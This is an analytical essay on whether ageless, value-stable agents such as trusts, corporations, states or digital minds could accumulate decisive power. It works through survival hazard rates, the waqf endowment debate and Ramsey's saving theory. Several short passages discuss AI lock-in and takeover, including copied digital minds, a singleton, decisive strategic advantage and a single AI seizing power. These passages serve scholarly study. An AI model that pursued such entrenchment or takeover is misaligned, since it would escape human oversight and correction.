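# Whether agents with indefinite lifespan and stable values could gain outsized power

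## The argument and the terms it uses

An agent with an indefinite lifespan and stable values is a person, institution or machine that has no built-in limit on its lifespan and whose final goals stay the same over time. A recurring argument in law, economics and writing about the long-term future is that such an agent could gain outsized power because it can save, wait and entrench itself for longer than its rivals.

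Parts of the idea are old. William Blackstone's *Commentaries* described the corporation in the eighteenth century as "a person that never dies", and in 1819 the American Chief Justice John Marshall compared it to "one immortal being". In *The Perpetual Corporation*, the legal scholar Schwartz (2012) takes such phrases literally and works out how an immortal investor should behave. A newer version concerns minds that run on computers. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a person can, would be potentially immortal and could allow those in power to preserve their values indefinitely.

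Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The agent survives for a very long time.
2. Its final goals stay the same throughout.
3. It therefore saves more, and plans over longer periods, than others do.
4. Its share of the world's resources grows as a result.
5. Other people, firms and governments do not stop it.
6. A large enough share becomes decisive power.

The conclusion requires all six premises to be true of the same agent. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26 per cent. The "therefore" in premise 3 depends on both premises 1 and 2, because an agent that will be alive in 300 years but expects to want something quite different by then has much less reason to save for that time.

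### Terms that are easy to confuse

An agent with an indefinite lifespan can still be destroyed. Delaware's corporate code grants a company "perpetual existence", but its shareholders or a court can dissolve it, another company can absorb it, and insolvency can end it. The corporate law scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel thought the phrase misleading because a corporation lasts only until somebody dissolves it. An agent's survival depends on its hazard rate, the chance per year that it will end given that it still exists, and ageing contributes only part of that rate.

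Ageing may do little to limit how long rulers stay in power. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman cite a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which estimated that an end to ageing would lengthen the average dictator's time in power by only four years. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. The two claims are compatible, because most dictators may lose power before old age can remove them, while in the regimes that do last, the state's aims shift when the leader dies.

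Stable values are final goals that stay the same even as beliefs, plans and methods change. They differ from fixed policies. If a founder instructs a trust to relieve poverty in a parish, the trustees can sell the farmland and buy shares without changing the goal. If the founder instructs them to hold that farmland for ever, they have a fixed policy, which may perhaps be ruinous. In practice, goals and methods can be hard to separate. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a mind might store its goals separately from what it learns, as an explicit formula for ranking outcomes, but that humans seem to store their values as a tangle of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. In a mind like a human's, learning new methods could slowly change the goals as well. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill also counts values as persistent if they include a procedure for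 reflecting on and revising them. An agent that follows such a procedure faithfully may end up with opinions its younger self would find strange, without having drifted in any sense the younger self would reject.

An agent is more patient the lower its discount rate, the yearly rate at which it gives less weight to later benefits. At a discount rate r, a payment of x due in t years is worth x/(1 + r)^t today. Schwartz compares two riskless investments, one that pays $1 a year for a century and one that makes a single payment of $100,000 at the end of the century. At 10 per cent, the yearly payments are worth more today, about $10 against $7 for the lump sum. At 3 per cent, they are worth about $32 and the lump sum more than $5,000.

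Schwartz attributes this kind of impatience to mortality, since people who may not live to collect money later prefer to have it now. An immortal investor should therefore apply a zero discount rate for impatience, or at least a lower one than a mortal would, though it should still account for the ordinary risks of the investment. It could hold assets that are hard to sell, wait out large price swings, find more projects worth funding, and be a more dependable partner. Each of these might raise its returns as well as its savings. But the reward for waiting depends on most other investors being unwilling to wait.

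Premise 3 needs separate support because long life is less closely tied to patience than Schwartz's argument requires. As the economist Robin Hanson writes in *Long Views Are Coming*, "even immortals can prioritize the short run". Schwartz cites a 2004 experiment with 123 adults aged 19 to 89 in which the oldest group discounted the future most, especially over long delays, as the mortality account predicts. But he also notes evidence that discount rates fall from childhood to middle age. People's remaining life gets shorter over those same years, so expected survival cannot fully explain how much they discount the future.

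Premise 4 is about wealth share, which is an agent's wealth as a fraction of all wealth. A fortune can grow without increasing its owner's share. At 3 per cent a year, a fortune becomes about 2.6 million times larger after 500 years, but if everybody else's wealth grows at the same rate, its owner still holds the same share. Tom Davidson makes the same point about countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In his example, the American economy is eight times the size of the British one, and if both grow at the same exponential rate, it is still eight times the size a century later.

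An agent's share of the world's wealth changes only if its wealth grows at a different rate from everyone else's. If the agent's wealth grows at rate g and everyone else's at rate h, the ratio of the agent's wealth to everyone else's is multiplied by ((1 + g)/(1 + h))^t over t years. An agent that starts with a millionth of the world's wealth and keeps a lead of one percentage point needs roughly 1,400 years to own half of it. That is not long for an agent that never ages, but almost no institution has lasted that long, and the lead has to hold on average for the entire time.

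Decisive power means enough power to get one's way against the combined opposition of everyone else. The closest established term is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2014 for a superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the superiority required depends on the period, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The entry adds that dominating the world may be far harder than threatening to destroy it. A government could have enough missiles to ruin every other country and still not govern any of them. Great wealth is also not enough if it depends on other people's courts and police, because the owner can lose it when those people change their minds.

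Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a related concept, the singleton, as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxation. A democratic world republic would qualify, so a singleton need not be a tyrant or even one agent in the ordinary sense. An agent with decisive power could set up a singleton, but a singleton could also come about by treaty, without any agent having built up a fortune over a long time.

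### The candidates at first sight

Premises 4 and 6 depend on what rivals do and on how wealth converts into control, so no candidate meets them by its nature. At first glance, the candidates look quite different on the other four premises.

| Candidate | Survives | Keeps its goals | Saves and plans for longer | Others let it grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who does not age | Yes, barring accident and violence | Doubtful; people change within an ordinary lifetime | Probably | Unclear |
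| Dynasty | As long as there are heirs | Doubtful; each heir may choose afresh | Sometimes | Within inheritance and tax law |
| Corporation | Yes, in law | Yes, if the goal is long-run profit | In principle; its managers and shareholders are mortal | Within competition law |
| Trust | Where the law allows perpetuities | Yes, by the founder's deed | Yes, if the deed requires it | Depends on the law |
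| Church | Yes, on the historical record | Largely | Yes | Varies with the state |
| State | Until conquest or revolution | Rarely; governments change | Rarely | Rival states resist |
| Digital mind | Yes, if copies exist in many places | Possibly, by exact copying | Depends on its goals | Unknown |

The trust, in which trustees hold property for purposes a founder has set, looks like the best fit among existing institutions, but perpetual trusts were illegal for a long time. *The Invisible Hand from the Grave* (2019), a philosophical article, describes perpetual control of assets by the wealthy as a practice that common-law countries had banned and is now returning.

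Corporations look weaker than their legal immortality suggests. The Santa Fe Institute's *Organizational Purpose and Longevity* reports that the five most valuable public companies in the United States are on average less than 30 years old, while the five private universities with the largest endowments average more than 250. Oxford and Cambridge are older still, and some religious bodies may outlast universities. These figures are the ages of today's leading institutions, not the lifespans of typical firms or universities. The ages of leading institutions are arguably more relevant to the argument about power, but the evidence is mixed, because the richest universities are old while the richest companies reached the top without a long history.

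Digital minds are on the list mainly because someone could copy them exactly and store the copies far apart, so neither ageing nor a local accident would end them. Whether anyone could build durable institutions from them is a technical question with its own literature.

### Three routes to power

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, complains that MacAskill's book conflates two ways the world's governing values could stop changing. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over and prevents any departure from its dictates. In the other, many agents compete in a stable environment without any of them taking over, and the competition makes the "fittest" values the most common.

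What longevity can explain depends heavily on whether values come to prevail through a takeover or through selection. After a takeover, the winner's values prevail, whoever the winner happens to be. Under selection, the environment largely determines which values persist, and a long life is one trait among many that may or may not help. An agent with unusual goals and an indefinite lifespan might therefore do very well through a takeover but disappear under selection.

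Hanson's central objection is that immortality alone doesn't produce stable values or a takeover. Firms, clubs, cities and nations are "roughly immortal", yet their values often change greatly. It is also easy to imagine a world of many competing immortals.

The objection counts against moving straight from premise 1 to the conclusion, but not against the longer argument, which treats stable values as a separate premise and needs three more premises to get from patience to power. MacAskill's later account, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, is also more careful about what long life does. The immortal in it are mostly people who already hold power when ageing ends, and who then keep it. His example is a Stalin who uploads his mind in the 1950s and staffs the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Immortality preserves a regime that Stalin already controlled. Hanson doubts that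 a sudden takeover by a single AI is likely.

Slow accumulation is a third route, and the one the six premises describe most directly. A patient owner spends a little less than its income every year and, without seizing anything, ends up with a share too large for the rest to resist. *Long Views Are Coming* gives a reason to expect something like this: competition should keep favouring units that can plan over long periods, until they have enough of an edge to dominate. Hanson places this in the future. He writes that organisations today can manage modest plans over a few years but fail badly at much longer ones, partly because a planner can build a comfortable career on a fifty-year plan that goes wrong after the planner has retired.

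This route combines elements of the other two. Its end point may resemble a takeover, but the owner must first survive centuries of competition, during which small handicaps add up just as small savings do. Hanson's *Long Views Are Competitive* gives the example of a firm whose costs are slightly higher than its rivals', which will almost certainly be in business next year but is much less likely to stay profitable for decades.

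Accumulation can be fast and need not depend on patience. Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all others without attacking any of them. In the mechanism he describes, growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, so an early lead widens by itself. RAND, the American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead in AGI that deployment and reinvestment turn into lasting dominance. In both cases the advantage comes from being ahead at the right moment, so a short-lived government could gain it as easily as an ageless one.

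### Lock-in

All three routes could end in lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course, but who still treats things like the weather as random.

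An earlier definition, in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), covered key aspects of civilisation's future that are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues reject it because "impossible" leaves unclear who is unable to make the change. For example, a regime might build its officials not to want to alter its laws, so that they could do so at any moment but never would. MacAskill adopts the newer definition for the same reason, since rulers who could change course but won't are among the central cases the word should cover.

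As its proposers admit, the definition does not distinguish a rash decision to make one person's current opinions permanent from the settled judgement of a society that has thought for a long time, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind. It is also broad enough to count human extinction as lock-in, though extinction leaves no human agent with any power. A dictator with decisive power who might yet hand it back, however, has not necessarily locked in very much.

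Lock-in can also happen in stages. MacAskill describes a government that can very probably hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure itself for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage succeeds with a probability of 95 per cent, the government has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, which cover 10,230 years. But if the probability stays at 95 per cent, the chance of surviving every stage falls towards zero as the number of stages grows. To last indefinitely, the government must make each stage safer than the one before, by enough that the risks of all the remaining stages add up to a small total.

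## Indefinite lifespan and the chance of surviving for centuries

The first premise is that the agent survives for a very long time. Ageing is one obstacle to this. A person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University, so few people live past 100. An agent that does not age avoids this rise. If its surroundings are equally dangerous in every century, its annual hazard rate stays at some constant h. It survives one year with probability 1 − h and t years with probability (1 − h)^t, which is very close to exp(−ht) for small h.

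| Hazard rate per year | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 500 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 4.6% | 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10^20 |

The bottom row shows the hazard rate at which 99 per cent of institutions fail within a century. At a hazard rate of 0.5 per cent a year, most institutions outlast a century, but only 0.7 per cent last a millennium. At that rate, an agent that needs 1,400 years to turn a millionth of the world's wealth into half of it has roughly 1 chance in 1,100 of lasting long enough. For an even chance, the hazard rate would have to be about 0.05 per cent a year.

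Nobody knows h for a new institution, and averaging the chance of survival over the possible rates can give a much higher result than calculating it from the average rate. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 90 per cent at the lower rate and 0.005 per cent at the higher rate, so the overall chance is about 45 per cent, almost all of it from the low-rate case. At the average rate of 0.505 per cent, the chance would be only 0.6 per cent.

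The 45 per cent figure assumes the low rate has an even chance of being the true one. If that chance is just 1 per cent, the chance of survival drops to 0.9 per cent. Over very long periods, survival depends mainly on how likely it is that anyone can build an institution that safe.

Mixed rates also complicate the historical evidence. If half the institutions in a group have an annual hazard rate of 1 per cent and half have a rate of 0.01 per cent, the average rate among survivors falls from about 0.5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent over 1,000 years. The average falls because nearly all the risky institutions have disappeared, even though none of the survivors has become safer.

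### Companies

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied 26,561 publicly traded companies in a North American database covering 1950 to 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the database and as dead when it stopped. About a quarter of the companies were already listed in 1950 or still listed in 2009, so their full lifespans were unknown. Excluding them gives a hazard rate of 9.9 per cent a year and a half-life of about seven years. These figures are too pessimistic because they omit many of the longest-lived companies. Including them gives a rate of 5.8 per cent, assuming the rate is constant. Two methods without that assumption give curves with rates of 7.2 and 7.4 per cent, or half-lives of a little over ten years.

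The risk hardly changed with age, except that it was lower in the first few years, perhaps because newly listed companies still have the money they raised. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that 19 of 1,513 UK companies survived the 70 years from 1948, which implies a similar risk of about 6.3 per cent a year.

Most of the North American deaths were not clear failures. Mergers and acquisitions made up 45 per cent of them, and bankruptcy and liquidation together only 8 per cent. If only bankruptcy and liquidation counted as death, the hazard rate would be about 0.5 per cent, though another 28 per cent of deaths were labelled "other" and some of those were presumably failures too. A company absorbed by a rival no longer pursues its own goals, so it has ended as an agent. But its shareholders still get paid, and a trust that owned some of the shares can buy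 others. Company death rates are therefore poor evidence about how long a fund that holds a few hundred companies will survive.

Daepp and colleagues also extended their result far beyond 60 years. They calculated that at a death rate of 10 per cent a year, 100 million companies would leave about 4,500 survivors after a century and none after two. They acknowledge that this may conflict with the existence of several companies in Japan and Europe that are hundreds of years old. The calculation is very sensitive to the rate. At 5.8 per cent, their own lower estimate, about 300,000 companies would survive one century and 900 would survive two. Their fitted curves also level off before every company has died, which they take to suggest that more companies may have extremely long lives than a constant rate implies. Very old companies can still fail, however. Kongo Gumi, reputedly the oldest company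 in the world, dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

Very old firms are easier to explain if survival follows a power law, in which the share still alive at age t is proportional to t^(−k). The hazard rate at age t is then about k/t, so it halves each time an institution's age doubles. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) contrasts this with a constant hazard rate, which is "memoryless" because the chance of surviving another year doesn't depend on age. With k = 0.5, an institution aged 100 has a hazard rate of 0.5 per cent a year and a 32 per cent chance of reaching 1,000, compared with 1 per cent if the rate stayed constant.

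*Equations of Motion for an Economy* (Nachtrieb, 2026) reports a power law in US Census Bureau data, which are not limited to listed companies. In the proposed mechanism, the cash reserve of a business that only just breaks even rises and falls at random, and the business closes when the reserve hits zero. Businesses that last have usually built up a large reserve. For single establishments, such as one shop or one factory, the predicted exponent is 0.5. A firm with several establishments ends only when the last of them closes, which lowers the predicted exponent for firms to about 0.3, close to the value in the data.

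Nachtrieb's findings and those of Daepp and colleagues could both be right, because many new firms are weak and close early, while companies that reach the stock market have already survived that stage. But Nachtrieb's power-law calculation covers only ages 1 to 30, so neither result is much help in predicting whether a firm will survive its third century.

### States

States seem to become more fragile as they age, at least for a while. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied the same kind of survival analysis to premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries, then stabilised. The pattern appeared in both of their samples, which Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) gives as 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800 in the MOROS database and 291 polities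 in the Seshat database. Scheffer and colleagues list environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes, without settling on one.

The hazard rate for old states plateaus at a high level. A constant annual hazard rate of 0.5 per cent would give an average lifespan of 200 years, which is about the average that Resilience reports. Since young states are safer than old ones, the rate for old states must be above 0.5 per cent. A state that has reached the plateau would then have less than a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting another millennium.

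Earlier studies disagree about the shape of the curve. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes Arbesman's analysis of 42 ancient empires, which found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. A study of 22 Chinese dynasties found a power law. That is hard to reconcile with the newer research, which found an upper limit of around 300 years for Chinese dynasties, according to Washington State University.

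Some of the disagreement may come from what counts as an end. MOROS uses the dates experts commonly give, and Kemp acknowledges that these can mark a complete collapse, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a coup that replaces one Chinese dynasty with another. A deposed dynasty loses its power, but the state it ruled may carry on with much the same officials and taxes. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only if it loses sovereignty for more than 25 years. Hazard rates should be lower under that definition.

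Political regimes, which can change while the state survives, vary even more. *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (2026) finds that many regimes change quickly while a few persist for unusually long periods. *Cliophysics* finds that regimes in some African countries have a U-shaped failure rate. The rate is high for a new regime, falls for a time, and then rises again as the regime loses legitimacy. Other countries in the study follow different patterns.

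In *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026) propose a mechanism for the ageing of empires. In their model, an empire's territory grows at a fixed rate minus an administrative burden that itself grows exponentially. Territory peaks when the burden cancels out the growth, then shrinks. They fitted the curve to 14 empires. For Britain, the fitted burden grows by about 7 per cent a year, which they compare with the growth in Colonial Service staff from about 1,000 in 1900 to nearly 18,000 in 1954.

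The model is weak evidence that large institutions must decline. All 14 empires had already declined, and the equation allows no other outcome, so a good fit can't show how likely decline was. The burden in the equation also keeps growing while the empire shrinks, which is odd if the burden comes from running a large territory. Roman and colleagues measured this burden differently in each case they checked: staff for Britain, government spending for Qing China and the square root of GDP for Nazi Germany.

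In the simulations of *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, very large states did not last correspondingly longer, even though few rivals could conquer them. About 30 per cent of all simulated states, including all the largest empires, collapsed from within when their elites came to outnumber the positions available to them. Growing neighbours annexed the rest. The model is of agrarian states, but it illustrates how an agent that outgrows its enemies can still face a substantial hazard rate.

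### The dispute over lost endowments

Companies and states are imperfect stand-ins for endowments meant to last for ever, which the writer Gwern Branwen considers directly. Tens of thousands of waqfs, the perpetual charitable endowments of the Islamic world, must once have existed, but very few survive. Gwern knows of no endowed temple, hospital or home from the Greco-Roman world that survives as an institution. Gwern also cites an estimate that 99 per cent of businesses and organisations fail within a century. At that rate, a fund would have a 1 in 10^240 chance of lasting 12,000 years, the period over which Hanson had discussed investing money.

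*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) makes three points in reply. First, the founders of many failed charities may not have intended them to be permanent. Second, the case against perpetuities holds only if the risk grows with the size of the fund. Third, the failures were not independent. Suppose a region has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a wave of expropriation, for example after a conquest, that destroys every waqf there. Each waqf then has a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If someone divides a billion-dollar waqf there into a billion one-dollar waqfs, all of them will probably be gone after 1,000 years. An observer might conclude that the chance of survival is below one in a billion, though it was 0.7 per cent for each waqf.

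Gwern rejects all three. Donors endowed masses for their souls until the Second Coming, Islamic law ruled out temporary waqfs, and most charities that closed had not reached a planned closing date. Several of the arguments against perpetuities do not depend on size. As for independence, real waqfs had separate managers, staff, tasks and property, so they were not slices of a single fund. Gwern allows that correlation will widen the margin of error, "but the percentage is what it is". Trammell replies that he meant the divided waqf only to illustrate his claim that any number of closures can be compatible with a fairly low hazard rate, and so with a non-negligible chance that a new waqf would last a millennium.

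Gwern is right that correlated failures do not bias the estimated survival rate. If each endowment has a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving, the expected share of survivors is 0.7 per cent whether they fail together or separately. But Trammell is right that when they fail together, the observed share can be far from the expected one. If one conquest destroys ten thousand waqfs, their loss provides about as much evidence as one independent failure, not ten thousand.

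As a rough illustration, suppose there were only 20 regions whose disasters were independent of one another, each observed for 1,000 years, and that a disaster destroys every endowment in its region. The chance that no region has any survivors is 87 per cent if the annual hazard rate is 0.5 per cent, but about 1 in 10,000 if the rate is 0.1 per cent. Even with this generous allowance for shared disasters, the near-total loss of old endowments is strong evidence against rates as low as 0.1 per cent and is about what one would expect at 0.5 per cent.

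The same record is evidence against the 4.6 per cent annual failure rate used in Gwern's calculation. At that rate, 50,000 waqfs would almost certainly leave no survivors after 500 years, so if even a few are that old, the typical rate was lower or some waqfs were much safer than others. A low rate could also explain the complete loss of Greco-Roman endowments. At 0.5 per cent a year, only about 1 in 13,000 would last 1,900 years, even if failures were independent.

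Trammell's objection therefore weakens the figure of 1 in 10^240 more than it weakens the broader case against perpetuities. Even at the 0.5 per cent rate in his own example, more than 99 per cent of waqfs disappear within a millennium. The figure is too low mainly because it treats one estimate of the hazard rate as certain. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new fund has a constant hazard rate of 0.01 per cent, its chance of lasting 12,000 years is about 3 in 10,000, which is still low for any one fund but far higher than 1 in 10^240.

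### Estimates for long-term funds

Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, breaks down the yearly risk to a charitable fund by cause. Dickens wants to work out how quickly donors should spend their money, so the estimates include events that would make the money useless as well as events that would end the fund.

| Cause of loss | Estimated yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% |
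| Superintelligent AI that makes money useless | 0.001% to 3% |
| Economic collapse | No estimate |
| Expropriation | 0% to 0.05% |
| Value drift in an institution | 0.5% |
| Value drift in an individual donor | 10% |

Dickens puts the total risk to an institution at 0.5 to 2.3 per cent a year, but the upper ends of the institutional rows in the table add up to 3.75 per cent. The 2.3 per cent figure seems to use another of Dickens's upper figures for AI, 1.78 per cent, and some of the AI risk overlaps with the risk of extinction. A fund's chance of surviving a century is 61 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.5 per cent, 10 per cent if it is 2.3 per cent, and about 2 per cent if it is 3.75 per cent. The AI range is the most dated part of the table because it relies on surveys and forecasts from 2020 and earlier.

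The expropriation figure comes from a history of investment returns in 23 major countries between 1900 and 2018. Only Russia and China had a nationwide expropriation, which gives a rate of 0.07 per cent a year if every country counts equally and 0.05 per cent if larger markets count for more. The data leave out seizures from a single owner, such as a church or foundation. Dickens suggests doubling the lower rate to 0.1 per cent to allow for these and thinks even this is probably too high, but a fund large enough to worry a government may face a higher risk than the average owner.

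The 0.5 per cent rate for institutional value drift matters most in the long run, but little evidence supports it. Trammell offered it in a podcast interview as a "very tentative" rate after a cursory look at institutions from the past thousand years that had aimed to last and had well-defined values. His figure covered expropriation as well as value drift. Dickens found some support in Sandberg's estimate that nations have a 0.5 per cent chance of ceasing to exist each year. But that estimate doesn't measure value drift in a fund, since a nation can survive with entirely different aims and a fund can outlive the nation that chartered it.

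Dickens guesses that the total will also be about 0.5 per cent in the distant future, because some of today's risks are unlikely to stay high. A 0.2 per cent yearly risk of extinction would give humanity a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting another 10,000 years, which seems far too pessimistic for a species that has already existed for about 200,000 years. Either the present risk is lower than that, or it will fall if people get through a dangerous period. Dickens thinks institutions may also get better at preserving themselves, which would lower the 0.5 per cent.

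Donors with the same goals can reduce the risk of losing everything by using several funds in different countries. If a revolution in France wipes out one donor's money, another's in Australia survives. If each fund had a 0.5 per cent risk of being wiped out each year, about 100 independent funds would have an even chance that at least one lasted 1,000 years. But if a fifth of that yearly risk came from disasters that would destroy every fund at once, no number of funds could raise the chance above 37 per cent.

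Spreading the money across many funds protects the goal better than it protects the wealth. The last survivor of 100 equal funds began with a hundredth of the total, and the group still loses an average of 0.5 per cent of its wealth every year. Dickens points out that such losses lower the expected return even when no single event can take everything. If the group would otherwise grow one percentage point a year faster than the rest of the economy, it would grow only half a point faster after these losses. Starting from a millionth of the world's wealth, it would then need about 2,800 years to own half, instead of 1,400.

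## Why patient owners gain on impatient ones

Premise 4, that the agent's share of wealth grows, relies on the effect of patience on saving. If two agents earn the same return, the one that discounts the future less saves more, so its wealth grows faster. A standard rule in economics gives the size of this effect.

Suppose an agent can lend money at an interest rate r and has a discount rate ρ. If it gives up £1 of spending this year, it can spend £(1 + r) more next year. Under the best plan it has nothing to gain by moving another pound in either direction, so £1 spent this year must be worth exactly as much to it as £(1 + r) spent next year. An extra pound is worth less to an agent that already spends a lot. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to c^(−η), where c is yearly spending and η is the curvature of utility, a measure of how quickly extra spending loses its value.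 If the agent spends c₀ this year and c₁ next year, the plan is in balance when

c₀^(−η) = c₁^(−η) × (1 + r)/(1 + ρ)

For small rates, spending therefore grows by about (r − ρ)/η a year. Spending rises if the agent's discount rate, ρ, is below the interest rate, r, and falls if it is above. Frank Ramsey derived a general form of the rule in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928).

### A worked example

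With η = 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of spending is worth the same however rich the agent already is. If two such agents have discount rates of 1 and 2 per cent and the interest rate is r per cent, their spending grows at r − 1 and r − 2 per cent a year. Whatever the interest rate, the ratio of the patient agent's spending to its rival's grows by about 1 per cent a year, which multiplies it by about 2.7 each century.

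From a millionth of its rival's level, the patient agent draws even after about 1,380 years. Other leads give very different results:

| Lead in yearly growth | Ratio multiplies each century by | Years to draw even from a millionth | Chance of lasting that long at a 0.5% hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1.6 | 2,760 | 1 in a million |
| 1 point | 2.7 | 1,380 | 0.1% |
| 2 points | 7.4 | 690 | 3% |
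| 5 points | 148 | 280 | 25% |

Greater curvature shrinks the lead. If both agents have η = 2, a one-percentage-point difference in their discount rates produces a lead of only half a point, which doubles the waiting time.

The rule is also demanding for the patient owner. An owner with logarithmic utility and no wages spends a fraction ρ of its wealth each year. If capital earns 5 per cent, the patient owner therefore reinvests 80 per cent of its income and the rival 60 per cent. The patient owner has to keep this up for more than a thousand years, even once it is enormously rich.

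This is one place where the argument needs stable values. Ramsey assumed a constant discount rate because he wanted successive generations to share one system of preferences. If people discounted the first fifty years more heavily than later ones, people planning in 1928 would weigh the year 2000 against 2050 at the low rate, but people alive in 2000 would use the high one. They would want to spend money that they were supposed to save under the plan.

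### Death as a form of impatience

As Schwartz argued, mortality makes people impatient. A person with discount rate ρ and a chance h of dying each year, who cares only about their own spending, acts as though their discount rate were about ρ + h. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, build this into a model in which everyone faces the same constant risk of death. At a return of 4 per cent, an ageless agent in such a model would build up wealth if its discount rate was below 4 per cent, while a person with a 2 per cent yearly risk of death would need a discount rate below about 1.9 per cent.

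Long life can therefore lead to more saving even if it doesn't change how a person feels about the future, which gives premise 3 some of the separate support it needs. Ramsey likewise observed that a man with a finite life "will save less than one who lives an infinite time".

An ageless agent still has a hazard rate, which has the same effect. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* points out that even a donor who gives future benefits their full weight has reason to discount for the risk of losing the money. If the 1 per cent discount rate in the worked example covers impatience alone, an agent that also accounts for its 0.5 per cent hazard rate acts as though its discount rate were 1.5 per cent. If the rival's rate is still 2 per cent, the agent's lead falls to half a percentage point, and its chance of drawing even falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The hazard both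 shortens the time the agent is likely to have and gives it a reason to save less.

Concern for heirs can cancel out this extra impatience. *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2023) uses a number ω between 0 and 1 to measure how much parents care about what happens to their descendants after their own death. If π is the parent's chance of surviving to the next period, the discount factor is multiplied by π(1 − ω) + ω. A parent with ω = 0 discounts for the full risk of death, while one with ω = 1 doesn't discount for it at all. A dynasty of parents with ω = 1 would save as much as an immortal with the same discount rate, provided the children went on to do the same.

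Annuities can also cancel out the extra impatience that comes from mortality, even without heirs. An annuity pays an income for life in return for capital that the insurer keeps when the customer dies. If 2 per cent of customers die each year and the insurer only breaks even, the survivors earn r + 2 per cent. With a death rate of h, the extra return offsets the extra impatience, since (r + h) − (ρ + h) = r − ρ, so the customer's spending grows as fast as an immortal's would.

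A mortal who buys an annuity leaves nothing behind. Ramsey considered an economy in which everybody does this, starting work with no capital and ending life with none. People who have the same discount rate but were born at different times together hold a constant amount of capital. The patient save when young and the impatient borrow, but neither group ends up with all the capital. If good annuities were available, an ageless agent's wealth would grow no faster than an equally patient mortal's, but the agent would never have to start again from nothing.

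### Ramsey's conjecture

The worked example treats the interest rate as fixed. A fortune large enough to matter would lower it, because each additional unit of capital earns less as an economy accumulates more. Ramsey dealt with this on the last page of his article. He assumed that the amount of labour is fixed and that families live for ever, each with its own constant discount rate. He also assumed that a certain income gives a family the most satisfaction it can have, which he called "bliss", and that nobody can survive below some lower income.

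If such an economy has settled at an interest rate r, any family with a discount rate below r must have reached bliss, or it would still be raising its spending. Any family with a discount rate above r must be at subsistence, or it would still be cutting back. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

This describes a possible steady state but leaves open whether an economy would reach it. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed the result in a model where households cannot go into debt. In the only steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital, and every other household spends exactly its wages. In 1982 Truman Bewley showed that when households can borrow freely, every household except the most patient one eventually spends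 nothing. His proof that this happens by a finite date requires a limit on how valuable the first pound of spending can be. Without that limit, spending can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it.

Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, gave the strongest version of Becker's result. Their assumptions are:

- a fixed number of households live for ever, and one of them is more patient than all the others;
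- each supplies the same amount of labour and cannot go into debt;
- all of them foresee future wages and interest rates perfectly, and none thinks its own saving affects them;
- extra spending is always worth something, and extra capital earns less and less.

Mitra and Sorger's "On Ramsey's Conjecture" (2013) proves that, in its model, the most patient household owns the entire capital stock from some date onward. This is true however capital is distributed at the start, even if that household has none, because it can save out of its wages. The theorem puts no limit on how late that date is, and it could be very late if households differ only slightly in patience.

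The proof uses continuous time, as Ramsey did. The result is less secure in models that divide time into separate periods, as Becker's did. In such models, economists have found examples in which the economy cycles or behaves chaotically, in which impatient households keep regaining some capital, and even one in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

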